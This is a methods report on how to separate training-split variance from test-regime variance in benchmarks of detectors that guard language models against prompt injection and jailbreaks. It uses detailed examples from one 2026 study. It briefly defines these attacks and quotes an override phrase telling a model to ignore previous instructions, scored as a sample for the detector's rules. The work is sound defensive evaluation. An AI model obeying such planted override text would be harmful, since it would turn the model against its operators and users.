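# Separating training-split variance from evaluation-environment variance in LLM robustness benchmarks

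## What makes a robustness score change from one run to the next?

A robustness benchmark measures how well a language model, or a filter that guards one, handles hostile or unfamiliar input. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of attacks the filter catches. That number changes when researchers retrain the filter on a different sample of examples, and also when they test the same filter on different attacks. A single published score shows only the combined effect. To separate the two effects, researchers vary one factor, hold the rest fixed and measure how much the scores spread.

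### Attacks, detectors and scores

A language model takes in one stream of text, which may hold its operator's instructions, the user's question and documents fetched by the application. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in that stream, such as a line in a web page telling the model to ignore its earlier rules, in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. In a jailbreak, the user tries, often through role-play, to get content that the model's safety training would normally lead it to refuse. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness, which is that a language model processes trusted commands and untrusted input together, while conventional software keeps them apart.

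One common defence is a detector, a classifier that labels each prompt as benign or adversarial. It computes a risk score for the prompt and blocks it if the score is above a threshold.

Developers build a detector using three sets of labelled prompts, all drawn from one collection called the in-distribution (ID) pool. They fit the classifier on the training set, use the validation set to choose among versions and set the threshold, and compute the final score on the test set, which they haven't used in either step. Akinrele and Gowda divide a pool of 992 prompts into 694 for training, 149 for validation and 149 for testing. One such division is called a split, and it is determined by a random seed, the starting number for a pseudo-random generator. The same seed always gives the same 694 training prompts, and a different seed gives a different 694.

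An out-of-distribution (OOD) regime is a test set from sources that the developers did not use for training or tuning. One such regime in the same study has 384 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection and 384 harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection. A test set is frozen if its items stay identical across all runs.

Three measures of performance recur in this field:

- Macro-F1 starts from the F1 score of each class, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the prompts with a given label deserve it) and recall (how many of the prompts that deserve the label get it), and averages the two. With 10 attacks and 90 benign prompts, a detector that labels everything benign is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0 for attacks and 0.95 for benign prompts, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.
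- ROC-AUC is the chance that a random attack gets a higher risk score than a random benign prompt. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign prompts score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack comes out ahead in three of the four pairs, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75.
- TPR at fixed FPR (true and false positive rate) is the share of attacks caught when the threshold lets through a stated share of false alarms. With 1,000 benign prompts, an FPR of 1% allows ten false alarms; if 350 of 500 attacks lie above the threshold that produces those ten, the TPR at 1% FPR is 0.70.

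ROC-AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) can lead to very different conclusions about the same detector. One of Akinrele and Gowda's detectors, which uses word frequencies and a few keyword flags, had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on a regime whose benign prompts imitate the wording of attacks. At 1% FPR, it caught about 1% of the attacks, about the same as random guessing.

### Where the variation enters

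*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a benchmark result as one realisation of a random variable, because the data are a sample and the learning procedure has random steps. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) lists 41 design choices that can lead a study to a false conclusion. For a detector, the main sources of variation come in roughly this order.

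1. Source datasets. Somebody decides which collections make up the ID pool. A pool of harmful requests teaches a detector something different from a pool of injected instructions.
2. The split. The seed determines which prompts of the pool go into training, which into validation and which into the ID test set.
3. Initialisation and data order. A neural network starts from random weights and goes through its training examples in shuffled order. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) cites a comparison by Dodge and colleagues, who found that the two contribute equally to variation in out-of-sample performance. The search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, can add randomness of its own.
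4. Threshold selection. Akinrele and Gowda choose the threshold that gives the highest macro-F1 on the validation set, and only 41 of its 149 prompts are benign. A few different benign prompts could move the threshold even if the classifier's weights stayed the same. This affects macro-F1. ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold at all, and for TPR at fixed FPR they read the threshold off the test results themselves.
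5. Test items. A test set is a finite sample from its source, and another sample would give a somewhat different score.
6. The test regime. Other sources bring other attacks and other benign prompts.
7. Sampling, judge and tools, where the system under test generates text. The same prompt can produce different answers on different tries, a second model often decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and an agent's tools may return different results. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, list known faults of such judges, among them a bias towards answers in a certain position and a bias linked to length.

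The source datasets, split, initialisation, data order and threshold belong to training because together they determine the detector. The regime, sampling, judge and tools belong to the evaluation environment because they can all change without changing the detector.

Test items also belong to the evaluation side, but they need separate treatment. Bouthillier and colleagues model their effect on accuracy with a binomial distribution, in which the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true accuracy p and n test items. For an accuracy of 96% on 149 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, or more if the errors are correlated. Measures at a low FPR are more sensitive to individual prompts. The ID test set in Akinrele and Gowda's study has 40 benign prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows less than one false alarm, and the result depends on the one or two benign prompts that look most like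 attacks. Freezing the test set keeps this uncertainty from showing up as a difference between runs but does not remove it.

Akinrele and Gowda retrained their own detectors on three splits and also ran LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector that they did not retrain. LLM Guard's scores on the frozen OOD regimes were identical all three times. On the ID test set, which changes with the split, its TPR at 5% FPR had a mean of 0.274 and a standard deviation of 0.043. Because the detector was unchanged, all of that spread came from the test items. For a retrained detector, the ID spread mixes the effect of new training data with the effect of new test prompts.

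### Two splits and two regimes

Suppose a team trains one detector on split A and another on split B, and tests both on the same two frozen regimes, X and Y. The scores below are invented, and each is a TPR at 5% FPR.

| | Regime X | Regime Y | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Split B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Each column keeps the test fixed and changes the training data. The detector trained on split A scores higher than the one trained on split B, by 0.04 on regime X and 0.12 on regime Y, for an average split effect of 0.08. Each row keeps the detector fixed and changes the test. From regime X to regime Y, the score drops by 0.20 for the split A detector and 0.28 for the split B detector, for an average regime effect of 0.24.

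The two column differences are unequal, so the training sample matters more on regime Y, the harder one. This inequality is the interaction. If changing the split had the same effect on both regimes, split B would lose 0.04 on regime Y, as it does on regime X, and would score 0.66 there. It actually scores 0.58, so the interaction is 0.08. The rows give the same answer (0.28 − 0.20).

The 0.58 alone could result from an unlucky split, a hard regime, a bad match between the two, or any mixture of these, and there is no way to tell which from the number. Two cells are enough for some purposes, provided they share a row or a column. In the diagonal pair, 0.90 from one publication and 0.58 from another, both the training data and the test differ, so the gap of 0.32 cannot be divided between them.

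Averages can mislead as well. If split A had scored 0.90 and 0.60 on the two regimes, and split B 0.86 and 0.64, the average split effect would be zero, even though redrawing the split would change the score by 0.04 on each regime, in opposite directions. The full table also has only one training run per split. A different initialisation might have changed some of these scores too, and measuring by how much would require more runs on the same split. A formal variance model extends the same subtraction to many splits, seeds and regimes.

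The evaluation regime can also have a large effect on scores that vary little between splits. RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder that Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned as a detector, had a mean macro-F1 of 0.954 on the ID test sets and 0.748 on the OOD regime of HarmBench and Alpaca. The standard deviations over the three splits were 0.035 and 0.027, so small that the score must have fallen on every split. This systematic drop in the mean is very weak evidence about split variance, which was if anything slightly lower on the OOD regime. Using more splits would give a more precise estimate of the OOD mean but would not be expected to raise it.

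ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) similarly distinguishes bias, a systematic displacement from the true value, from precision, how closely results agree with one another. The parallel is imperfect because a robustness score has no accepted true value and each regime has its own mean. Differences between those means count as environment variance when a researcher treats the regimes as a sample of the settings where a detector might be used.

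### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

The usual terms for agreement between results, repeatability and reproducibility, come from metrology, the science of measurement, and computer scientists have used them inconsistently. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines repeatability as how closely results agree under a *repeatability condition of measurement* (entry 2.20). Under this condition, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location all stay the same, and the measurements are repeated within a short time on the same or similar objects. Reproducibility is how closely results agree across different locations, operators and measuring systems. Under the JCGM definition, the different systems may use different procedures, and a specification should state which conditions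 changed and which did not, as far as practical.

ISO defines reproducibility more strictly. Different operators in different laboratories use different equipment, but they apply the same method to identical test items. ISO treats repeatability and reproducibility as the two extremes of precision, with intermediate conditions between them.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results hold up, defines three terms in *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020). A result is repeated if the same team obtains it again with the same setup, reproduced if a different team obtains it with the original authors' code and data, and replicated if a different team obtains it with materials it developed independently. Before May 2020, ACM used the ​last two terms with their meanings swapped. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains the change as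 a move towards the usage of other sciences, but it left a mismatch with the VIM. Reproducing a result now requires the same measuring system under ACM's definition, while reproducibility in the VIM involves different ones and so comes closer to what ACM calls replication.

Gundersen and colleagues use another definition, under which a study is reproducible if independent investigators, working from its documentation, reach the same conclusion. The scores may differ. For example, if one detector beats another by 0.05 in the original study and by 0.03 in the second, and both differences are significant, the finding is reproducible.

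Akinrele and Gowda call their two extra splits repeatability experiments. The label is defensible if they are measuring the training recipe, since each run follows the same procedure of drawing 694 prompts from the same pool and training on them. It doesn't fit if they are measuring a particular trained detector, because a new split produces a new detector. In plainer usage, repeatability means agreement between reruns under the same conditions, and reproducibility means agreement under stated changes. By those definitions, a redrawn split is a mild test of reproducibility, because only the sample of training data changes while the team, code and OOD tests stay the same.

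The distinction matters because strict repeatability can be easy to achieve. Gundersen and colleagues point out that fixing the seeds gives the same outcome on every run if everything else stays the same, and that such agreement does not make a finding robust. In the invented table above, the detector from split A could score 0.90 on regime X in a hundred reruns with fixed seeds, and the detector from split B would still score 0.86.

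## How can an experiment redraw the training data while keeping the tests fixed?

Researchers can measure how much the training data matter by splitting one pool of prompts several ways, training the same kinds of detector on each split, and running every detector on the same test sets. If a score on those test sets changes, the cause must lie in training, because everything else stayed the same. Akinrele and Gowda used this design in their May 2026 study. They made three splits (A, B and C), trained sixteen detectors on each, and tested all of them on the same three out-of-distribution (OOD) regimes.

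### The pool and the frozen regimes

The ID pool contains 992 prompts (721 attacks and 271 benign prompts) from three public collections. AdvBench supplies harmful requests. JailbreakBench supplies harmful and benign ones, and *JailbreakBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, explains that each of its 100 harmful requests is paired with a benign one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused donations. Deepset supplies prompt injections and benign prompts. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which examines how confident detectors are when they miss an attack, the Deepset injections are direct ones that stand alone as prompts, while other datasets cover instructions buried in a longer document.

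The three OOD regimes come from other collections, and each has as many attacks as benign prompts:

- The primary regime is the set of 768 prompts from HarmBench and Alpaca.
- The hard-negative regime has 678 prompts. Its 339 attacks come from the r1char9 prompt-injection dataset. Its 339 benign prompts come from NotInject, whose authors laced harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" or "system". A detector that reacts to vocabulary alone will raise many false alarms here.
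- The standard injection regime has the 3,986 prompts of the Qualifire benchmark, which does not rely on benign prompts that imitate attacks.

Attacks make up 73% of the pool but 50% of each regime, so a threshold that suits the pool may suit the regimes less well. That mismatch is the same on all three splits, so it should affect the average scores more than their spread.

### Removing duplicates and leaks

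Before splitting the pool, Akinrele and Gowda cleaned every prompt the same way. They converted variant forms of a character to a standard one (Unicode NFKC normalisation), removed spaces at the start and end, and collapsed repeated spaces. They left punctuation and common words alone, since either might help identify an attack. They then checked the cleaned text for duplicates, conflicts (presumably identical prompts with opposite labels) and leakage between the pool and the OOD regimes. They don't report how many prompts each check removed.

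These checks matter for the spread of scores as well as the average. If a prompt occurs twice in the pool, one copy can land in the training set and the other in the ID test set, where the detector can score well by memorising it. If an OOD prompt is also in the pool, it will land in the training set for about 70% of seeds (694 out of 992). The OOD score would then vary with the seed for a reason unrelated to how well the detector generalises.

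Matching the cleaned text, as Akinrele and Gowda describe it, would catch copies but miss close variants, which are common in AdvBench. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts about crimes under US law, notes that AdvBench has 24 prompts about bombs, which often differ in only a word or two. If all 24 entered the pool, a random split would put about 17 in the training set and about seven in the validation and test sets. The ID score would then partly measure performance on near-copies of training prompts. Near-copies probably also make the split variance smaller than it would be in a more varied pool, because detectors trained on different samples from a repetitive pool learn much the same thing.

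One remedy is to keep similar prompts together when dividing the data. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company preprint, used five-fold cross-validation on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. This method splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The main run assigned prompts to parts one by one. A second run kept variants of the same parent prompt in the same part, along with near-duplicates (prompts that share about 80% or more of their combined text fragments). The difference between the two results estimates how much the leakage inflates the detector's scores. Akinrele and Gowda have no comparable check.

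The pool and the primary regime also draw on related sources. *JailbreakBench* traces 27% of its harmful requests to HarmBench and the related TDC collection, and all the attacks in the primary regime come from HarmBench. The leakage filter should have removed exact copies, but reworded versions could remain. The primary regime may therefore be slightly more familiar to the detectors than its label suggests, and the score could depend a little on which of these prompts the seed puts in the training set. I expect the effect to be small, since the pool of 992 contains at most 27 such prompts.

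### Sixteen detectors and one procedure

Five of the sixteen detectors use the frequencies of single words and word pairs in a prompt, weighted by TF-IDF so that terms found in few prompts count more. Four of these five also use keyword flags or rule-based scores. Logistic regression turns these features into a risk score. Seven other detectors use BGE, a ready-made encoder that converts a prompt into a list of numbers. Akinrele and Gowda left BGE's weights unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on its output. Some versions add rules or a second detector for uncertain cases. The remaining four detectors use fine-tuned encoders, either RoBERTa or the similar DeBERTa.

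Many of the detectors also use the Instruction Boundary Violation Score (IBVS), a set of hand-written rules with fixed weights that Akinrele and Gowda devised. A prompt that orders the model to ignore all previous instructions and encode a secret word in base64 scores 8.4 points: 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding request and 2.0 for the combination. Because the rules are not fitted to the data, a given prompt has the same IBVS on all three splits, and only the weight that a trained detector gives the score can change.

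For each split, the procedure was the same:

1. A seed divides the pool into a training set (504 attacks and 190 benign prompts), a validation set (108 and 41) and a test set (109 and 40).
2. The researchers fit each detector on the training prompts.
3. For the fine-tuned encoders, they compare checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training. They keep the one with the highest macro-F1 on the validation set at a provisional threshold of 0.5.
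4. They set the final threshold on the same validation prompts, again by macro-F1.
5. With the detector and the threshold now fixed, they run the ID test set and the three OOD regimes.

Steps 3 and 4 use only validation data, for two reasons. First, a researcher who picked the checkpoint with the best score on HarmBench and Alpaca would be picking partly for luck on those 768 prompts, and the published score would be too high. Second, when comparing regimes, a researcher who tuned a new threshold for each one would give every detector a setting that suits the attacks it is tested on, which an operator facing unknown attacks cannot do. Goehausen and Sousa count per-dataset tuning among the systematic weaknesses of published detector evaluations, and *Confidently Wrong* also uses a single frozen operating point for all its test sets.

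The equal counts in step 1 prevent one split from doing better merely because it has more training data or a larger share of benign prompts. Akinrele and Gowda mention keeping class proportions the same, but not the proportions of the source collections. One split's training set may therefore have contained more Deepset injections than another's, and the measured split effect includes any effect of that difference.

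The three splits also overlap because they come from the same pool. Two random splits of these sizes share on average about 486 of their 694 training prompts, but only about 22 of their 149 ID test prompts. So a new seed replaces about 30% of the training set and about 85% of the ID test set. The resulting spread estimates the variation from redrawing the split from this pool. Collecting a new pool would probably produce more variation.

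Cross-validation also redraws the training data, but it doesn't keep the tests fixed. In Goehausen and Sousa's experiments, the training prompts and test prompts both change from fold to fold, so the spread across folds combines the effects of both changes. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, the method in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), has the same problem because the dataset held out of training becomes the test set.

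### What the ± values measure

The ± values in Akinrele and Gowda's tables are sample standard deviations over the three splits. What they measure depends on the test set and on whether the metric uses the threshold from step 4.

| | ROC-AUC and TPR at fixed FPR | Macro-F1 and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen OOD regime | Retraining | Retraining and threshold choice |
| ID test set | Retraining and new test prompts | Retraining, threshold choice and new test prompts |

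Retraining here means using new training prompts, choosing a checkpoint on a new validation set, and possibly changing the encoders' training seed. TPR at fixed FPR belongs in the left-hand column because it does not use the validation threshold.

The threshold can account for much of the spread between splits. On the standard injection regime, the plain BGE detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.803 with a standard deviation of 0.0003, so it ranked attacks above benign prompts about equally well on all three splits. Its macro-F1 varied more, at 0.715 ± 0.021. Because the ranking hardly changed, most of that spread probably comes from the threshold, which the researchers chose each time on a different set of 149 validation prompts.

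The word-frequency detector with keyword flags and an early form of IBVS is a more extreme case. On the hard-negative regime, its macro-F1 was 0.632 ± 0.234, while its ROC-AUC was 0.781 ± 0.027. The ROC-AUC suggests that the detector learned roughly the same thing on each split but that the cut-off fell in very different places. The macro-F1 alone would have suggested that it learned something very different each time. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, meaning that the risk scores do not match actual probabilities well, but they acknowledge that they ran no dedicated calibration tests.

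### LLM Guard as a control

The design assumes that the OOD test sets were identical and that scoring them twice gives the same result. LLM Guard can be used to check this because Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain its classifier, a DeBERTa model from the company Protect AI. They included LLM Guard as a reference product, to see whether an established safeguard also does well in some regimes and badly in others.

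LLM Guard's TPR at 5% FPR was 0.206 on the primary regime, 0.003 on the hard-negative regime and 0.333 on the standard injection regime. The standard deviation across runs was zero on all three, as it should be for an unchanged detector on unchanged prompts. It would very likely have been above zero if the test sets had differed between runs or the scoring had a random component.

On the ID test set, where the prompts did change, the spread of 0.043 matches the standard error expected from the binomial formula for a detection rate of 0.274 on 109 attacks. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because an estimate from three runs could have come out quite differently.

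RoBERTa's TPR at 5% FPR on the ID test set was 0.957 ± 0.067 and DeBERTa's was 0.945 ± 0.052. The changing test prompts account for part of both spreads, but their effect depends on the detector, so subtracting LLM Guard's 0.043 from these spreads would not give the effect of retraining. A detector that catches nearly every attack has less room to vary between samples than one that catches a quarter of them.

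A standard deviation of zero can also mean that a detector failed completely. One of the BGE hybrids had a TPR of 0.000 ± 0.000 on the hard-negative regime at both 1% and 5% FPR. The researchers did retrain this detector on each of the three splits, and it caught no attacks in any of those runs.

### Results across the regimes

The table below lists the best retrained detector for each test set, first by macro-F1 and then by TPR at 1% FPR, followed by DeBERTa's results on all four test sets. RoBERTa + IBVS feeds RoBERTa's output and the rule-based score into a small logistic regression. BGE + IBVS uses the same rules to adjust BGE's uncertain decisions.

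| Test set | Best macro-F1 | Best TPR at 1% FPR | DeBERTa macro-F1 | DeBERTa TPR at 5% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID test | RoBERTa + IBVS, 0.954 ± 0.035 | DeBERTa, 0.744 ± 0.119 | 0.935 ± 0.030 | 0.945 ± 0.052 |
| Primary OOD | DeBERTa, 0.753 ± 0.042 | RoBERTa + IBVS, 0.456 ± 0.026 | 0.753 ± 0.042 | 0.522 ± 0.026 |
| Hard-negative OOD | TF-IDF, 0.808 ± 0.056 | DeBERTa, 0.352 ± 0.192 | 0.731 ± 0.058 | 0.600 ± 0.369 |
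| Standard injection OOD | BGE + IBVS, 0.730 ± 0.009 | RoBERTa + IBVS, 0.118 ± 0.006 | 0.637 ± 0.031 | 0.293 ± 0.048 |

A different detector has the highest macro-F1 on each of the four test sets, although RoBERTa without IBVS ties with the hybrid on the ID test. In every row, the detector that leads at 1% FPR is different from the macro-F1 leader. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that no detector is best in general and that the choice should depend on the attacks and the false-alarm budget an operator expects. LLM Guard's results are consistent with this. On the standard injection regime, its macro-F1 of 0.724 is close to the best retrained detector's, and it caught more attacks at 1% FPR than any of the retrained detectors they compared it with. On the hard-negative regime, its macro-F1 was only 0.454.

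Some of these leads are more solid than others. On the primary regime, DeBERTa's mean macro-F1 is 0.003 above that of RoBERTa + IBVS, but both have standard deviations of 0.03 or more, so I would call that a tie. RoBERTa + IBVS has a much more convincing lead at 1% FPR on the same regime (0.456 ± 0.026 against 0.337 ± 0.004 for DeBERTa). Three numbers can't lie further than about 1.15 standard deviations from their mean, so RoBERTa + IBVS must have been ahead on all three splits. DeBERTa's lead at 1% FPR on the hard-negative regime is less certain. TF-IDF had 0.232 ± 0.091 there, and DeBERTa's spread was much larger, so the order may well have been different on one of the splits.

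TF-IDF does well on the hard-negative regime, even though this regime is meant to be hard for detectors that rely on vocabulary. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to regularities in the wording of these particular datasets and don't take it as a sign of general robustness. Adding keyword flags, which look for phrases such as orders to disregard the rules, lowered TPR at 5% FPR from 0.545 ± 0.101 to 0.047 ± 0.035, presumably because the benign prompts contain many of the same phrases. The two ranges are so far apart that the flags must have hurt on every split, so three splits are enough to settle the direction of the effect, and any one of them would have shown it.

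DeBERTa's results on the hard-negative regime are the study's most striking evidence of split variance. Its three trained detectors had a TPR at 5% FPR of 0.600 ± 0.369 on that regime. Because a detection rate can't exceed 1, this mean and standard deviation imply that DeBERTa caught at least 81% of the attacks on its best split and at most 28% on its worst. The test prompts were identical, so this difference has to come from training. An ID test would not have revealed it, since the same detectors had a stable macro-F1 of 0.935 ± 0.030 on the ID test set. Their TPR at 5% FPR also varied little on the primary regime.

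The spread also depends on the metric, and by macro-F1, DeBERTa's spread on the hard-negative regime was only 0.058. An FPR of 5% on 339 benign prompts allows 16 false alarms, so the highest-scoring benign prompts determine the threshold. If one of the trained versions gave very high scores to a few dozen NotInject prompts full of trigger words, the threshold would have to rise above the scores of most attacks. The training set had only 190 benign prompts to teach the model that words like "ignore" can be harmless, and the seed determined which 190. This explanation is plausible, but Akinrele and Gowda did not test it.

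### What the paper leaves unclear

Akinrele and Gowda labelled each result by split (A, B or C) but report only the means and standard deviations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the split that was bad for DeBERTa was also bad for RoBERTa, or whether DeBERTa's worst split on the hard-negative regime was also its worst on the primary regime. A split that was bad for both models would point to an unlucky sample of training prompts, which ought to hurt several detectors at once. Comparing DeBERTa's worst split across regimes would help show whether split and regime interact, since a split that is simply poor should do badly in every regime.

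They also don't say whether the encoders' training seed changed along with the split. Their "different fixed random seeds" divide the pool, but fine-tuning also needs random numbers for initialisation and data order. If the training seed changed each time, DeBERTa's spread combines the effects of new data and a new training seed. If it stayed the same, the three versions began from the same weights, but the spread still depends on that one seed, and another might have made DeBERTa more or less sensitive to the split. They report no repeated runs on the same split, which could have separated the two effects.

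This problem hardly arises for the logistic-regression detectors. With the usual penalty on large weights, logistic regression has a single best solution, and a solver that runs to the end will find practically the same one from any starting point. So when TF-IDF's TPR at 5% FPR on the hard-negative regime varies by 0.101, the cause is almost certainly the new training prompts. Redrawing the split can therefore move a detection rate by ten percentage points even when initialisation has almost no effect. But this does not show how much of DeBERTa's 0.369 comes from the split and how much from initialisation. DeBERTa's variation may be larger because fine-tuned encoders are more sensitive to the choice of training prompts than word-frequency detectors are, because of the random start, or both.

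Other researchers can't easily fill these gaps yet. The paper gives the optimiser, the learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵), the weight decay and the warm-up schedule, but not the seeds or the number of training epochs. According to the abstract, the code will be released, but web searches in October 2026 found no public repository. More splits would need little computing power. Akinrele and Gowda report that a full rerun of their notebook took about 40 minutes on a laptop once the models and data were in place. If that includes the fine-tuning, ten more reruns would take less than seven hours.

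## How can the spread in scores be divided among its sources?

Statisticians divide the spread by writing each score as a sum of parts and estimating how much each part varies. For one kind of detector, trained on several splits and tested on several regimes, the sum is:

score = mean + split + regime + split-by-regime interaction + residual

The mean is the average score over all the splits and regimes that researchers could have drawn. The effect of a split or regime is the difference between its average score and that mean. The interaction is any further shift specific to one pair of split and regime. The residual is the variation that remains when researchers repeat a run with the same split and regime, for instance with a new training seed.

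This is a crossed model because every split is paired with every regime. It assumes that the parts vary independently, so their variances add. The variance of a single score is then σ²ₛ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₛᵣ + σ²ₑ, where the terms come from the split, the regime, their interaction and the residual.

The invented scores from the start of the report illustrate the arithmetic. The detector from split A scored 0.90 on regime X and 0.70 on regime Y, and the one from split B scored 0.86 and 0.58.

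1. Interaction and residual. Predict each score from the averages alone. For split A on regime X, that gives 0.80 + 0.88 − 0.76 = 0.92, which is 0.02 away from the actual 0.90. The other three predictions also miss by 0.02. The squared misses add up to 0.0016, and dividing by (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1 leaves 0.0016 as the estimate of σ²ₛᵣ + σ²ₑ.
2. Split. The split means, 0.80 and 0.72, have a variance of 0.0032. Each averages over two regimes, so half of the 0.0016 is in there too. Without it, σ²ₛ is 0.0024.
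3. Regime. The regime means, 0.88 and 0.64, have a variance of 0.0288. Taking off the same 0.0008 leaves 0.028 for σ²ᵣ.

The standard deviation is 0.04 for interaction and residual combined, 0.05 for the split and 0.17 for the regime. The regime accounts for 88% of the total variance.

The subtractions can produce a negative estimate if the component is small, although a true variance cannot be negative. Researchers usually report zero in this case, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in an analysis of automated essay scoring.

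### The variance of an average

Suppose a team trains on S splits, tests on R regimes and repeats each combination K times. Each component shrinks with the number of independent draws behind it. The team draws a split effect only S times, however many regimes it uses, and a regime effect only R times, however many splits it uses. The average of all the scores therefore has the variance:

σ²ₛ/S + σ²ᵣ/R + σ²ₛᵣ/(SR) + σ²ₑ/(SRK)

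The last term assumes a fresh residual for every score. In practice, researchers train a detector once and run it on all R regimes, so an unlucky initialisation can lower all R scores together. That shared effect of the training seed needs its own component, σ²ₜ, which the team draws SK times:

σ²ₛ/S + σ²ᵣ/R + σ²ₛᵣ/(SR) + σ²ₜ/(SK) + σ²ₑ/(SRK)

With three splits, three regimes and two training seeds per split, the divisors are 3, 3, 9, 6 and 18.

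This decomposition has no separate term for test items. On a frozen test set, their sampling error becomes part of the regime effect. If some prompts are hard only for detectors trained on certain splits, this error also becomes part of the interaction.

### Which components a design can identify

| Design | What the scores can show |
| --- | --- |
| One split, several regimes, one run | The sum of regime, interaction and residual |
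| Several splits, one regime, one run per split | The sum of split, training seed, interaction and residual |
| Several splits crossed with several regimes, one run per split | Regime; split and training seed together; interaction and residual together |
| The same with two or more training seeds per split | Regime, split, training seed, interaction and residual, each separately |
| Cross-validation or leave-one-dataset-out | Training and test effects mixed, because both change at once |

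One run per cell is not enough to separate interaction from residual. If the split B detector does worse on regime Y than its other scores would predict, its training sample may lack something needed for regime Y, or that one training run may have turned out badly. Distinguishing between these explanations requires another training run on split B.

The same limit applies to much larger designs. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses five factors, which gives 31 effects, but it has only one observation per cell, so the highest-order interaction can't be separated from the error. For this reason, Anand (2026) ran every combination three times in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks scored by a language model.

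Each repeat must be a new run. In Anand's study, the service that relayed the requests initially returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeats, so the residual came out as zero and the judges looked perfectly consistent. A detector study that reused the training seed would have the same problem, and the analysis would assign all the leftover variation to the interaction.

### RoBERTa and TF-IDF on three regimes

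Akinrele and Gowda crossed three splits with three frozen regimes and trained once per split, but published only a mean and a standard deviation for each regime. The table gives the macro-F1 of two of their detectors. The pooled split SD is the root mean square of the three regimes' standard deviations.

| | Primary | Hard-negative | Standard injection | SD of the three means | Pooled split SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
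| RoBERTa | 0.7477 ± 0.0270 | 0.6360 ± 0.0545 | 0.6427 ± 0.0423 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| TF-IDF | 0.4961 ± 0.0387 | 0.8082 ± 0.0563 | 0.6728 ± 0.0241 | 0.157 | 0.042 |

For RoBERTa, the last two columns correspond to variances of 0.00392 and 0.00183. The 0.00183 estimates the split (including training seed), interaction and residual components combined, because all three make scores differ within a regime. The 0.00392 estimates the regime component plus a third of the interaction and residual components, because each regime mean averages over three splits. A split effect common to all regimes doesn't contribute to the 0.00392, because it moves the three means together.

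This puts bounds on the regime component. If the whole 0.00183 is due to the split, nothing needs to be subtracted, and the regime SD is 0.063. If the whole 0.00183 is interaction and residual, a third of it must be subtracted, which leaves a variance of 0.00331 and a regime SD of 0.058. For TF-IDF, the bounds on the regime SD are 0.155 and 0.157. The regime therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variance of a single RoBERTa score and 93% of the variance of a single TF-IDF score, even though the two detectors vary about equally from split to split.

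The published figures give far less information about the split component and the interaction. Both sets of invented scores below have RoBERTa's published means and standard deviations.

| | Same order: A | B | C | Mixed order: A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.775 |
| Hard-negative | 0.582 | 0.636 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.691 | 0.582 |
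| Standard injection | 0.600 | 0.643 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.600 | 0.643 |
| Mean | 0.634 | 0.675 | 0.717 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.666 |

In the left half, split C is best everywhere. The split SD comes out at 0.040, and interaction and residual together have an SD of 0.014. In the right half, the best split changes with the regime. The split component is zero after a negative subtraction, and interaction and residual have an SD of 0.051. (The regime SD is then 0.055, slightly below the lower bound, which assumes that the split estimate is not negative.)

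If one split is better in every regime, it probably contains more useful training prompts, and somebody could look for what those prompts have in common. If the ranking of splits changes from regime to regime, no split is generally better.

### Three regimes chosen by hand

Dividing the regime component by R makes sense if the regimes are a random sample from some population of test settings. Akinrele and Gowda's three regimes are not a random sample, because they chose the hard-negative regime for its difficulty and nobody has a complete list of attack settings to sample from. The range of 0.058 to 0.063 therefore describes how RoBERTa's score varies over these three regimes, and other regimes could give a very different figure.

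A single unusual condition can greatly change the share of variance attributed to a source. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under four wordings of the instructions. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing had left out a fifth wording. Many responses to it were cut off because it didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

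The alternative is to treat the regimes as fixed, reporting each one separately and making no claim about others. The right choice depends on what the study is meant to find out. Messing treats test questions and wordings as random samples but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose a model on purpose. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats its four safety benchmarks as random, because the aim was to test whether a model would keep its position on other benchmarks.

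### The share due to test items

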